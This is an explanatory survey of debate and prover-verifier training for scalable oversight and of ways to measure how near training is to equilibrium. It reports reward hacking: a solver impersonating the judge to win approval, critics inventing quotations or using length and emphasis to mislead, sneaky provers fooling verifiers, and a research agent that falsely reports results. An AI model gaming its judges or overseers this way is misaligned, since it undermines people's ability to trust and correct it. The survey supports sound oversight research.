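Learning can settle on an equilibrium in which players would lower their own payoffs by mistake in situations that rarely come up. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) showed this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder from 1 to 40 of 40 units. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers 1 and the responder accepts, because 1 is better than nothing. But offering 9 is also an equilibrium if responders would refuse anything less.

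In their simulations, strategies that earn more than average become more common, while a small share of each population learns a strategy at random. Gale and colleagues call this share the noise level. Starting with every strategy equally common, the usual final offer depended on which side was noisier:

| Noise level | Usual final offer |
|---|---|
| Responders 10 times as noisy as proposers | 9 |
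| Both equally noisy | 7 |
| Proposers 10 times as noisy as responders | 2 or 3 |
| Proposers 100 times as noisy as responders | 1 |

A simpler version of the game shows why. The proposer can make a high offer, which gives each player 2, or a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts. Low offers give the proposer a higher average payoff than high offers only if more than two thirds of responders accept them. A responder who refuses a low offer loses 1. But if only 1% of offers are low, refusing them lowers the responder's average payoff by just 0.01 per game, so learning corrects this mistake very slowly.

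Meanwhile, random choices push responders towards an even mix of accepting and refusing low offers, an effect called drift. If drift keeps the share who would accept below two thirds, proposers keep making high offers, so responders rarely see a low offer to learn from. Gale and colleagues proved that such a state is stable if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, even when both noise levels are tiny. They expect responders to be noisier when offers are low, because people take less care when they have less at stake.

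When the simulations included this effect, the final offer also depended on the starting point. It was 3 if all responders began by demanding at least 3, and 6 if they began by demanding at least 6. Most starting demands of 10 or more led to a final offer of 10.

The simulations could also appear to have finished when they hadn't. In runs that eventually reached an offer of 1, the mix of offers first became constant to five decimal places while the usual offer was still 7 or 9.

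Drift doesn't always have this effect. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, a low offer would be the proposer's better choice even when only half the responders accepted. Learning would then lead to low offers whichever side was noisier.

### A critic that seldom meets a false claim

Drift could also weaken a critic in debate. In the earlier game with free checking, a bluff scores 1 if the checker misses it and −1 if the checker catches it. The checker loses 2 by failing to check a bluff, but nothing by failing to check an honest claim. If the claimant rarely bluffs, the checker has little reason to keep checking.

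The table applies the equations of Gale and colleagues to this game. It assumes that the checker has a noise level of 1% and that its random choices are split evenly between checking and not checking.

| Claims that are bluffs | How often the checker checks | Average score for a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | −0.95 |
| 1% | 81% | −0.62 |
| 0.1% | 55% | −0.10 |

As the claimant becomes more honest, the checker becomes less careful and the penalty for bluffing almost disappears. If the checker's random choices favoured agreement, it could end up checking less than half the time. Bluffing would then benefit the claimant until the checker learned to check again.

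These figures are inferred from a model of simple learners, and trained critics may behave differently. A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so practice at finding common errors might preserve its ability to find rare ones. But training the network for something else could weaken that ability faster than random drift would.

### The pull of the pretrained model

Debaters and attackers usually start as pretrained language models, and training often penalises them for moving away from the original model. The standard penalty is a weight times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original's. This penalty can make the original model's influence permanent.

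Suppose both players in the stag hunt pay this penalty with a weight of 1. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, so training can't end at different equilibria depending on where it starts. But the position of that equilibrium depends heavily on the original model:

| Original model hunts stag | Players at equilibrium hunt stag |
|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 22% of the time |
| 80% of the time | 86% of the time |

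The original model therefore still influences the outcome even when a penalised game is proven to have only one equilibrium, as with the attacker-defender method AdvGame. With a penalty weight of only 0.1, the stag hunt again has two equilibria, one where players almost always hunt stag and one where they almost always hunt hare. The policies at the start of training can then determine which one is reached.

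In experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, training the attacker before the game began made the final defender more robust on average and seemed to make results more consistent between runs. This fits Anil and colleagues' experience that a player may learn little from an opponent that starts out too weak.

AISI's *Learning Theory* research agenda includes the open question of which starting weights and training settings reliably lead to which outcome. It also includes the question of whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

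## What have experiments with trained debaters, provers and verifiers found?

Experiments show that debate can train a model to give better answers, but they don't show that training gets close to an equilibrium. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, two debaters eventually stopped improving against each other and accuracy stayed high, but only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Without that limit, the critic learned to fool the judge. Most studies measured task accuracy or win rates, and none of those described here measured the equilibrium gap.

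### Early training of debaters

The first attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first improvement. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question about a story, and training favoured the speeches that did better with the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. Training a model to argue without an opponent (consultancy) brought no such gain.

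The researchers compared debaters by their win rates against other checkpoints, which ranks the debaters but doesn't show how much a new opponent could gain against the best of them. They also assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas debate guarantees concern which answer a model chooses to defend.

### Debate with a weaker judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model scores the answers of the model being trained. The trained model often learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at DeepMind let the model choose its own answer and tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking.

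The training game has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. One network of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the problems. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of training the judge is weaker than the model it judges.

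The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained Alice with the same judge but no critic, and separately with an answer checker that rewarded her only for correct answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
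| Answer checker | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain of 2 points is small, and it comes from four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

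They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

The judge's reliability was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but remained stable for much longer with one.

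When Alice had no critic, she learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob, saying that her reasoning was sound. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop this habit in debate, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

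Some of the extra stability may have come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Both changes would slow reward hacking even if the critic had no effect.

An experiment with a weakened judge suggests that the debate itself also helped. This judge had no hidden reasoning, and its visible reply had to be under 50 words. It was more reliable with one critique than with none, and more reliable still when Alice added a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the standard judge. The lower learning rate can't easily explain why a rebuttal would help.

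### A plateau in cross-play

A steady win rate in self-play doesn't show that the players have stopped changing, because their improvements can cancel out. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, in which each player faces opponents from other checkpoints. In a run with a 100-word limit, they tested Alice against the current Bob and against versions of Bob from 5% of training earlier and 5% later.

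Against a fixed Bob, later versions of Alice won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Bob improved against a fixed Alice for roughly the first 25% of training. After those points, neither improved consistently. Alice's accuracy on new problems also levelled off at about 40%, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

This is some evidence against the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues worried about. If each version of Bob had kept finding a reply to the latest Alice, later Bobs would have kept beating slightly older Alices. But the test could miss a cycle that repeats within 5% of training, or gains too small to distinguish from noise.

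The plateau is much weaker evidence of a small equilibrium gap. Alice faced only nearby checkpoints from her own run, all of which had learned from similar games. The Go program KataGo also played well against familiar opponents, but it lost to attackers that researchers trained specifically to beat it. A critic with a new style of argument might still gain a lot against the final Alice.

A separate experiment suggests that Bob plateaued because this judge was hard to learn from. The researchers kept Alice fixed and used the known answers to reward Bob in two ways. He learned to judge her solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for judging correctly himself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.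 So Bob can stop improving even though he could learn to recognise more of Alice's errors than his critiques convey.

### A critic that learns to fool the judge

In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The team now expects critics to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

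This failure can happen even if training reaches an exact equilibrium. The players' payoffs are the judge's votes, so the equilibrium depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the truth. If Bob has a trick that works on every solution, using it is a best response. Alice then loses whether she is right or wrong and has little reason to be right.

The reward gap Δ from the earlier bounds quantifies this. Suppose that, against the best-prepared critic, Alice wins 90% of the time with a right answer and 30% with a wrong one. Then Δ is 0.6, and by the 2ε/Δ bound, an equilibrium gap ε of 0.015 limits avoidable wrong answers to 5%. If the critic finds a trick that cuts these win rates to 2% and 1%, Δ falls to 0.01, and the same 5% limit requires an equilibrium gap of 0.00025.

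More training can therefore bring the players closer to equilibrium while making the answers worse. Alice has a good reason to answer correctly while Bob is untrained and hasn't found the trick, but training him fully may remove that reason.

The word limit prevents Bob from writing the longest critiques, so the plateau is evidence about a game with short critiques. If the rules allowed longer ones, Bob would gain a lot by switching to them.

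The 100-word limit may also be too short for Bob to explain a subtle error, and limiting his length didn't stop all of his tricks. With 150 words, he used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. With the weakened judge, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute part of Bob's advantage to the order of play. He can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique. They want Bob to have some advantage because it forces Alice to be very convincing. After training, they keep only her first answer, so they can accept Bob lying as long as Alice's answers improve. They also worry that limiting Bob could stop him from pointing out real flaws.

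#### Why another team saw more judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse over time.

These two findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning favours answers that receive more reward than the alternatives, so accuracy can rise as long as right answers receive more than wrong ones, even if the judge rejects most of both. But accuracy may stop rising, or fall, if the critic becomes so persuasive that this difference disappears.

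The DeepMind team attributes the different outcomes mainly to the models and problems. In the other experiment, the starting model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, so it had little left to learn. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The DeepMind study used stronger models and harder problems, and it updated all of the models' weights.

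The word limits may be at least as important. DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge when it could write freely, despite the stronger models and harder problems. Neither comparison isolates a single cause. DeepMind's main results and the other team's findings both concern accuracy and the judge's reliability, and don't show how far the debaters were from equilibrium.

### Training that overrides its starting instructions

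DeepMind's experiments also provide a limited test of whether the starting point determines where training ends. In some runs, the prompt told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Alice's accuracy was very low at first, but despite the instruction it rose during training to about the same peak as with the normal prompt.

Bob's instructions also made little difference with the standard judge. He ended up equally adversarial whether his prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Early in training, he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did, because his reward was higher whenever the judge voted against Alice.

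With the weakened judge, however, a Bob prompted to mislead the judge kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge remained less reliable than when Bob had the usual prompt, though Alice still reached roughly the same accuracy. Training may not have corrected Bob's habit because he was already winning debates with it.

These runs all began with the same weights, and a prompt is a fairly mild way to change a model's behaviour. Dishonesty learned over long training might be much harder to remove.

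### Does the critic need training?

If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could train only Alice and avoid the risk of cycling.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this idea without changing any weights. For each question, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge estimated the solver's chance of winning for each pair of solution and critique. The group then simulated training by best-of-n selection, which draws n options at random and keeps the one that scores highest for the player.

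A larger n puts more pressure on the player to win. A single random draw picks the top-scoring of 50 solutions 2% of the time, compared with 18% for best-of-10 and 33% for best-of-20. The researchers could vary n separately for the solver and the critic, which is hard to do in real training.

The experiments used 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised the solver's win rate on programming questions but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques did not significantly improve accuracy further.

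In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, training with a critic whose weights stayed fixed did no better than training with no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic was essential.

The difference may come from how strongly each method optimizes the solver. Best-of-n chooses a solution separately for each question, so it can't learn a trick on one question and apply it to the next. Reinforcement learning can teach the solver such tricks, including Alice's habit of impersonating the judge. A fixed critic might therefore be enough against best-of-10 selection but not against a long training run. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the solver has started to exploit the weaker one, and says that its samples were too small to rule out modest gains.

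Because the method samples a finite set of solutions and critiques, one could calculate exactly how much each player would gain by choosing differently among them. Arcadia Alignment reported win rates and accuracy rather than these gains, which would give only a lower bound on the full equilibrium gap.

#### What a critic adds before training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also trained no debaters. It compared judges given a critique with judges given only the solver's defence of its own answer, across five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The critic could agree with the solver, and both could win, so the game wasn't zero-sum. The study measured the judge's accuracy, and there was no equilibrium to look for.

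Debate made the judge more accurate in three of the five pairs and had no significant effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Because there were only five pairs, this pattern is only a plausible hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account of the work, adds a mathematics test and reports that debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

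In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. If these judges rewarded a solver, the gap between its probability of winning with a right answer and with a wrong one would therefore be 0.07 to 0.10 larger.

That describes only the start of training. A developer could run the same test before training to see whether a critic is likely to help, but the result could change as the critic learns. DeepMind's Bob, for example, often conceded at first but hardly ever did later.

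### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the prover-estimator protocol, in which an estimator gives probabilities for the prover's sub-claims. They used questions about long passages of text, and other language models checked the final sub-claims.

The main experiment used two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The estimator trained after every round of debates to match the checkers' verdicts, and the prover trained with reinforcement learning after every fifth round. Neither clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its forecasting errors fluctuated without a consistent trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days.

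Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't reliably produce equilibria that models can learn. Their evidence is weak because the prover hardly changed during training, with its divergence from the original model staying almost flat. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a prover responds to those incentives.

The prover also could not find stable decompositions, and the estimator could not form good probabilities, though the theorem assumes both abilities. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the original claim. The estimator put every probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

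The training setup also differed from the protocol. The estimator learned to predict the checkers' verdicts, whereas in the protocol it loses whatever the prover earns. Guan and Hou recorded rewards, forecasting errors and the prover's divergence from its original policy, but not the equilibrium gap. The prover's near-zero reward and unchanging policy are signs that it had barely begun to learn, though they could easily be mistaken for convergence.

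The study's proposed next steps are to make the checkers more reliable, train the estimator by itself until its probabilities are accurate, and only then let both players learn. The last step would be to test obfuscated arguments, since the debates were too shallow to produce them.

### Provers that try to fool a verifier

Prover-verifier games replace the fixed judge with a verifier that learns. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to play such a game on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover earned reward for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. A smaller verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

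Training alternated between the prover and the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned from solutions by provers from all earlier rounds, which made it harder for the prover to succeed by reusing an old trick. Over the rounds, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first and the prover best-responds, then at equilibrium the helpful prover is always right and convincing, and no prover can get a wrong answer accepted. The theorem assumes that the prover can use any mapping from problems to solutions. They acknowledge that real networks don't meet this assumption, and that their training can find only an approximate local equilibrium.

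They also trained new provers purely to fool the verifier, and found that later verifiers were harder to fool. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to measuring the equilibrium gap, because it tests how much an attacker could still gain. But it covers only the prover's side of the game, and only the kinds of attacker they tried.

Training the helpful prover to be clear also made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The paper calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

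#### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by splitting the prover's job in two. A solver first learns to answer correctly and then stays fixed. A translator then rewrites its solutions so that a verifier can check them, while a sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. Kim and Lee proved that, at equilibrium, the honest translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the honest translator's correct solutions and rejects all wrong solutions.

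The researchers tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as solver and translator and a smaller Qwen model as verifier. They also ran their own version of the ordinary game for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Translator in the decoupled game | 56.9% |
| Helpful prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

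The translator kept the solver's accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the game was near equilibrium, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator followed 99.8% of the time. The harder requirement is that the verifier reject every wrong solution. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. However, Kim and Lee didn't measure how often a new attacker could fool the final verifier.

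They also didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check. One of their example problems asks how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the honest translator calculates 42 and 126 and states the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same solution but gives 126 as the answer. The honest solution had become shorter, but it left out the step that a reader would most need to check.

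The training procedure also departed from the theory. To save computing power, Kim and Lee ended a round as soon as the sneaky translator's average verifier score overtook the honest one's, so the sneaky translator didn't train all the way to a best response. The theorem also requires every honest translation to earn a higher reward than any that changes the solver's answer, but in training, an honest translation with a below-average verifier score got the same penalty as one that changed the answer.

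In Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through training. It ended at 22.3%, much lower than the 60% that Kirchner and colleagues reported, but the two experiments used different models and learning algorithms. Kim and Lee suggest that the prover's lack of room to reason before writing the solution may be another major cause. The helpful prover was probably far from a best response, because a right answer always earns more than a wrong one in the theoretical game, and the same original model could reach 57% when trained as a solver.

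The sneaky prover stalled in the fourth round. After eight passes through the training data, its solutions still hadn't matched the helpful prover's average score from the verifier, and Kim and Lee ended training there. The verifier may have become hard to fool, or the sneaky prover may have failed to learn a better attack. The first would bring the game closer to its equilibrium, while the second would leave it short of equilibrium, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two.

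## How can the distance from equilibrium be measured?

A developer can show that an equilibrium gap is large by finding one opponent that exploits the model. Showing that the gap is small is much harder, because the claim covers every possible opponent. No existing method can show this for debates between language models at the precision that the prover-estimator theorem requires.

### What a developer would have to show

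Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI worked out in 2025 what a full safety case for debate would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
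2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising much.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Theorems about debate mostly support claim 2. Claim 1 is the one that requires a measurement, and Buhl and colleagues split it into three sub-claims:

- Some pair of policies forms an approximate equilibrium without needing unrealistic computing power. A proof could establish this.
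- Training has converged to a local equilibrium. The evidence would be that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable.
- This local equilibrium is also an approximate global equilibrium.

There is little evidence for the last sub-claim. Buhl and colleagues note that efficient algorithms can find the equilibrium of a game small enough to write out as a table, but consider this weak evidence because debate isn't such a game. They argue that if training stops in the wrong place, the most likely reason is under-exploration, meaning that a model doesn't try strategies that would earn it more reward. They call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. They also have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck at a poor local optimum, and they don't yet know how to guarantee enough exploration.

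The safety case has a second gap under claim 2, where it needs evidence that arguments are stable enough that small errors don't change the verdict.

Under-exploration is hard to measure because a strategy that a model never tries doesn't appear in the training records. UK AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* includes the question of how to measure it. One suggestion is to draw many answers from a trusted model, keep the best, and see how much more reward it earns. The difference would help a developer estimate the minimum that better exploration should achieve.

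### Flat reward curves and cross-play

A flat reward curve is evidence that the current training method has stopped finding improvements, which supports only the sub-claim about a local equilibrium. In self-play, a flat curve may not support even that sub-claim because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, the win rate can stay constant while both players keep changing.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a model's average score against a copy of itself can't measure its distance from equilibrium, because that average is 0 throughout training. In rock-paper-scissors, the average is 0 even if the model always plays rock, which an opponent can beat every time by playing paper. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) uses this game to show that a policy with no randomness can be as exploitable as possible.

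Cross-play between checkpoints gives more information. Suppose the current Alice beats the current Bob in 60% of debates but beats an earlier version of Bob in only 52%. Bob could then raise his winning probability by 0.08 by returning to that earlier policy, so the equilibrium gap is at least 0.08. If no checkpoint does better than the current Bob, as in the later part of DeepMind's run, the developer has ruled out gains from switching to those checkpoints, but other policies could still do better.

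An agent's losses to a very strong opponent can still understate how exploitable it is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play Leduc, a much simplified form of poker. They calculated exactly how much a perfect exploiter would win from this agent, which was about 2.39 per game, slightly more than from a player who acts at random. But the agent lost only 0.72 per game to a policy almost exactly at equilibrium, or 30% of what a perfect exploiter would win.

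The equilibrium policy won so little because it protects its own payoff without targeting the opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. A debater could likewise do reasonably well against an excellent opponent and still have a weakness that a specialised opponent would exploit every time.

### Training a fresh opponent

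A more direct test is to freeze one player and train a new opponent only to beat it. Because the frozen player no longer adapts, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the players can't keep cycling through strategies in response to each other. The developer then repeats the test with the roles reversed.

The result is only a lower bound on the gap, because the gap depends on the best policy a player could switch to, and the trained opponent may not be the best. If a fresh Bob raises Bob's winning probability from 40% to 45%, the gap is at least 0.05, but another Bob might reach 70%. If the fresh Bob gains nothing, the lower bound is 0, which already holds in every game. A failed search is reassuring only if there is reason to think it would have found a weakness if one existed.

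Timbers and colleagues tested how well such a search works in games where they knew the exact answer. The opponents in these tests used a neural network, looked ahead before each move and had access to the frozen player's policy.

| Game | Frozen player | Share of the possible winnings found |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained agent | 93% |
| Liar's dice | Random | 94% |
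| Liar's dice | Trained agent | 97% |
| Texas hold'em with restricted betting | Random | 99% |
| Texas hold'em with restricted betting | Always calls | 69% |

The lowest figure is surprising because a player who always calls is about as simple as an opponent can be. An older method designed for poker found 99% of the possible winnings against that player, but only 65% against the random player. Apart from sampling error, every method gives a valid lower bound, so a developer should try several and use the highest result.

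The search can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program by self-play and saved checkpoints. Their fresh opponent learned to exploit the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps, but none from 100,000 steps or later. They think it never won a game against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from. The program was still far from perfect, since even when it searched ahead before moving, it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. A developer who looked only at the fresh opponent's results could not have distinguished the later checkpoints from an unbeatable program.

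Buhl and colleagues suggest a version of this test for under-exploration, in which the developer freezes Alice and trains Bob further. If Alice's reward didn't fall much, they would count that as evidence against under-exploration. But her reward would also stay the same if Bob kept neglecting the same strategies as before. Training several new Bobs from different starting points would make the test more convincing, especially if some began with strategies the original Bob never used.

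The difficulty of finding an exploit is also informative. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess player who loses only to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both are as exploitable as possible, but the first is much harder to exploit. A developer could therefore report how much computing power it used to search for an exploit, even when the search can't bound the gap. This would give some evidence of how the model would fare against attackers with similar resources, though in the Go studies a successful attacker could be trained with far less computing power than its victim.

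### Exact calculation in small games

In a small enough game, a computer can find the exact best response to a frozen policy. It starts at the end of the game and works backwards, choosing the best action in each situation that the player can distinguish. Because this search covers every alternative, it gives the true equilibrium gap.

Rudolph and colleagues made this practical for five games with about 6 to 27 million such situations each. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They cut the calculation to between 30 and 90 seconds by using a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree.

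Researchers had mostly relied on small games such as Leduc poker, which has only 936 situations. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these are poor tests, because a player can do well by learning precise behaviour in a few recurring situations. Debate is much more like a large game, where a player has to do well in a vast number of situations it never met in training.

They used the calculation to compare seven learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Simple policy gradient methods, which make actions with good results more likely, did at least as well as methods adapted from algorithms with convergence proofs. So a convergence proof for an idealised algorithm was not a good guide to which neural network would end up closest to equilibrium.

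The remaining gaps were large by the standards of debate theory. After 10 million training steps, one of the best methods had an exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe, where payoffs range from −1 to 1. An algorithm that stores a separate policy for every situation reached about 0.0004. The prover-estimator example requires a gap below 2.4 millionths, nearly 60,000 times smaller than 0.14. Preliminary runs suggested that longer training would reduce the networks' exploitability.

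A developer can't calculate the gap exactly for a realistic debate. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words, so a computer couldn't list even the possible critiques of one solution. But the developer could build a miniature debate, calculate its gap exactly, and check how much of that gap a trained opponent finds. This would reveal a poor search method, although the poker results show that a method's success rate can vary widely even within one game.

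### Bounding the gap from above

To know whether a safety guarantee applies, we need an upper bound on the distance from equilibrium that we can compare with the guarantee's tolerance. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shows how to compute such a bound from sampled games without exploring every possibility.

Their method records the part of the game tree that play has reached. For the rest, it assumes that a player who switched policies would get the highest possible payoff, and that a player who didn't switch would get the lowest. It also adds a margin of error for random events, which shrinks as samples accumulate. If no player could gain more than ε even under these pessimistic assumptions, the true gap is at most ε with high probability. Zhang and Sandholm call the result a certificate.

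Certificates work well when most of the game tree doesn't matter. In chess, for example, you can prove that a move wins without studying the alternatives to it. Zhang and Sandholm got useful bounds in experiments that explored a small fraction of the game. But *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) proves that some games with hidden information have no small certificate.

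Debate is a difficult case because each debater has many possible replies. Suppose Bob wins 10% of debates with his current critiques. The records don't rule out an untried critique that would win every time, so the upper bound on his gain is 0.9. Running more debates with the current Bob doesn't lower this bound, because he could still switch to an untried critique. To lower it, the developer would need a reason to believe that untried critiques can't do much better, such as a theorem about the judge.

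In two-player zero-sum games, a proven regret bound also gives an upper bound on the gap from equilibrium, without any search for opponents. But it covers only the average strategy over training, and developers have no such proof for how large neural networks are usually trained. Zhang and Sandholm write that the worst-case bounds for earlier sampling methods grow at least in proportion to the number of situations in the game, which would make them useless for debate.

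Measuring regret from the training records doesn't avoid this problem, because finding the best fixed policy in hindsight requires finding a best response to all the opponents in the run. If the developer can only compare against policies that training finds, the result is again a lower bound on regret.

### Judging success by the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a much simpler test for prover-estimator debate. They write that a developer can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded.

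In the earlier prover-estimator example, an honest prover with stable arguments earns at least 1/4,096 on average. If a prover is wrong on a fraction p of questions, a well-prepared estimator can limit its average payoff to (1 − p)/4,096 plus a small error. A payoff near 1/4,096 should therefore mean that the prover is nearly always right.

This test doesn't require knowing how much the prover could gain by changing its policy. Suppose its payoff is at least 98% of 1/4,096, the estimator is within 1% of 1/4,096 of its best response, and the small error is also 1% of 1/4,096. Then the proof's inequality gives

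p ≤ 2% + 1% + 1% = 4%.

The developer also doesn't have to show that the prover has stable arguments, because the upper limit on a dishonest prover's payoff holds without them.

The assumption about the estimator is the weak point. If the estimator could still gain about 0.00024, a prover that is always wrong might earn the same payoff as an honest one. The developer therefore needs an upper bound on the estimator's possible gain, which training a fresh opponent can't provide. The estimator's network must also be large enough to carry out the strategy in the proof, human judgement must be correct, and the test questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions.

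The prover's payoff is better for detecting failed training than for confirming success, because payoffs outside the expected range are easier to interpret. If the prover earns much more than 1/4,096, the estimator must be far from its best response, because a good estimator could hold any prover to about that amount. If the prover earns clearly less, it is either answering dishonestly or failing to find stable arguments it can defend. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, which would count as a failure on this test.

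### How many debates a measurement takes

Even with the right opponent, a developer has to estimate average payoffs from a limited number of debates. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is always sufficient, however the payoffs vary. For independent debates with payoffs between −1 and 1, an estimate is within t of the true average with 95% confidence after

n = 2 ln(40)/t²

debates. For t = 0.01, this is about 74,000. For t = 2.4 millionths, it is about 1.3 trillion. At one cent per debate, the first measurement would cost about $740 and the second about $13 billion.

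Measuring a possible gain takes more debates than measuring a single average, because the gain is the difference between two averages. To estimate it to within 0.01, a developer would need about 148,000 debates with the current opponent and the same number with the new one. A developer who tries many opponents and picks the one with the highest score should retest that opponent on new debates, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

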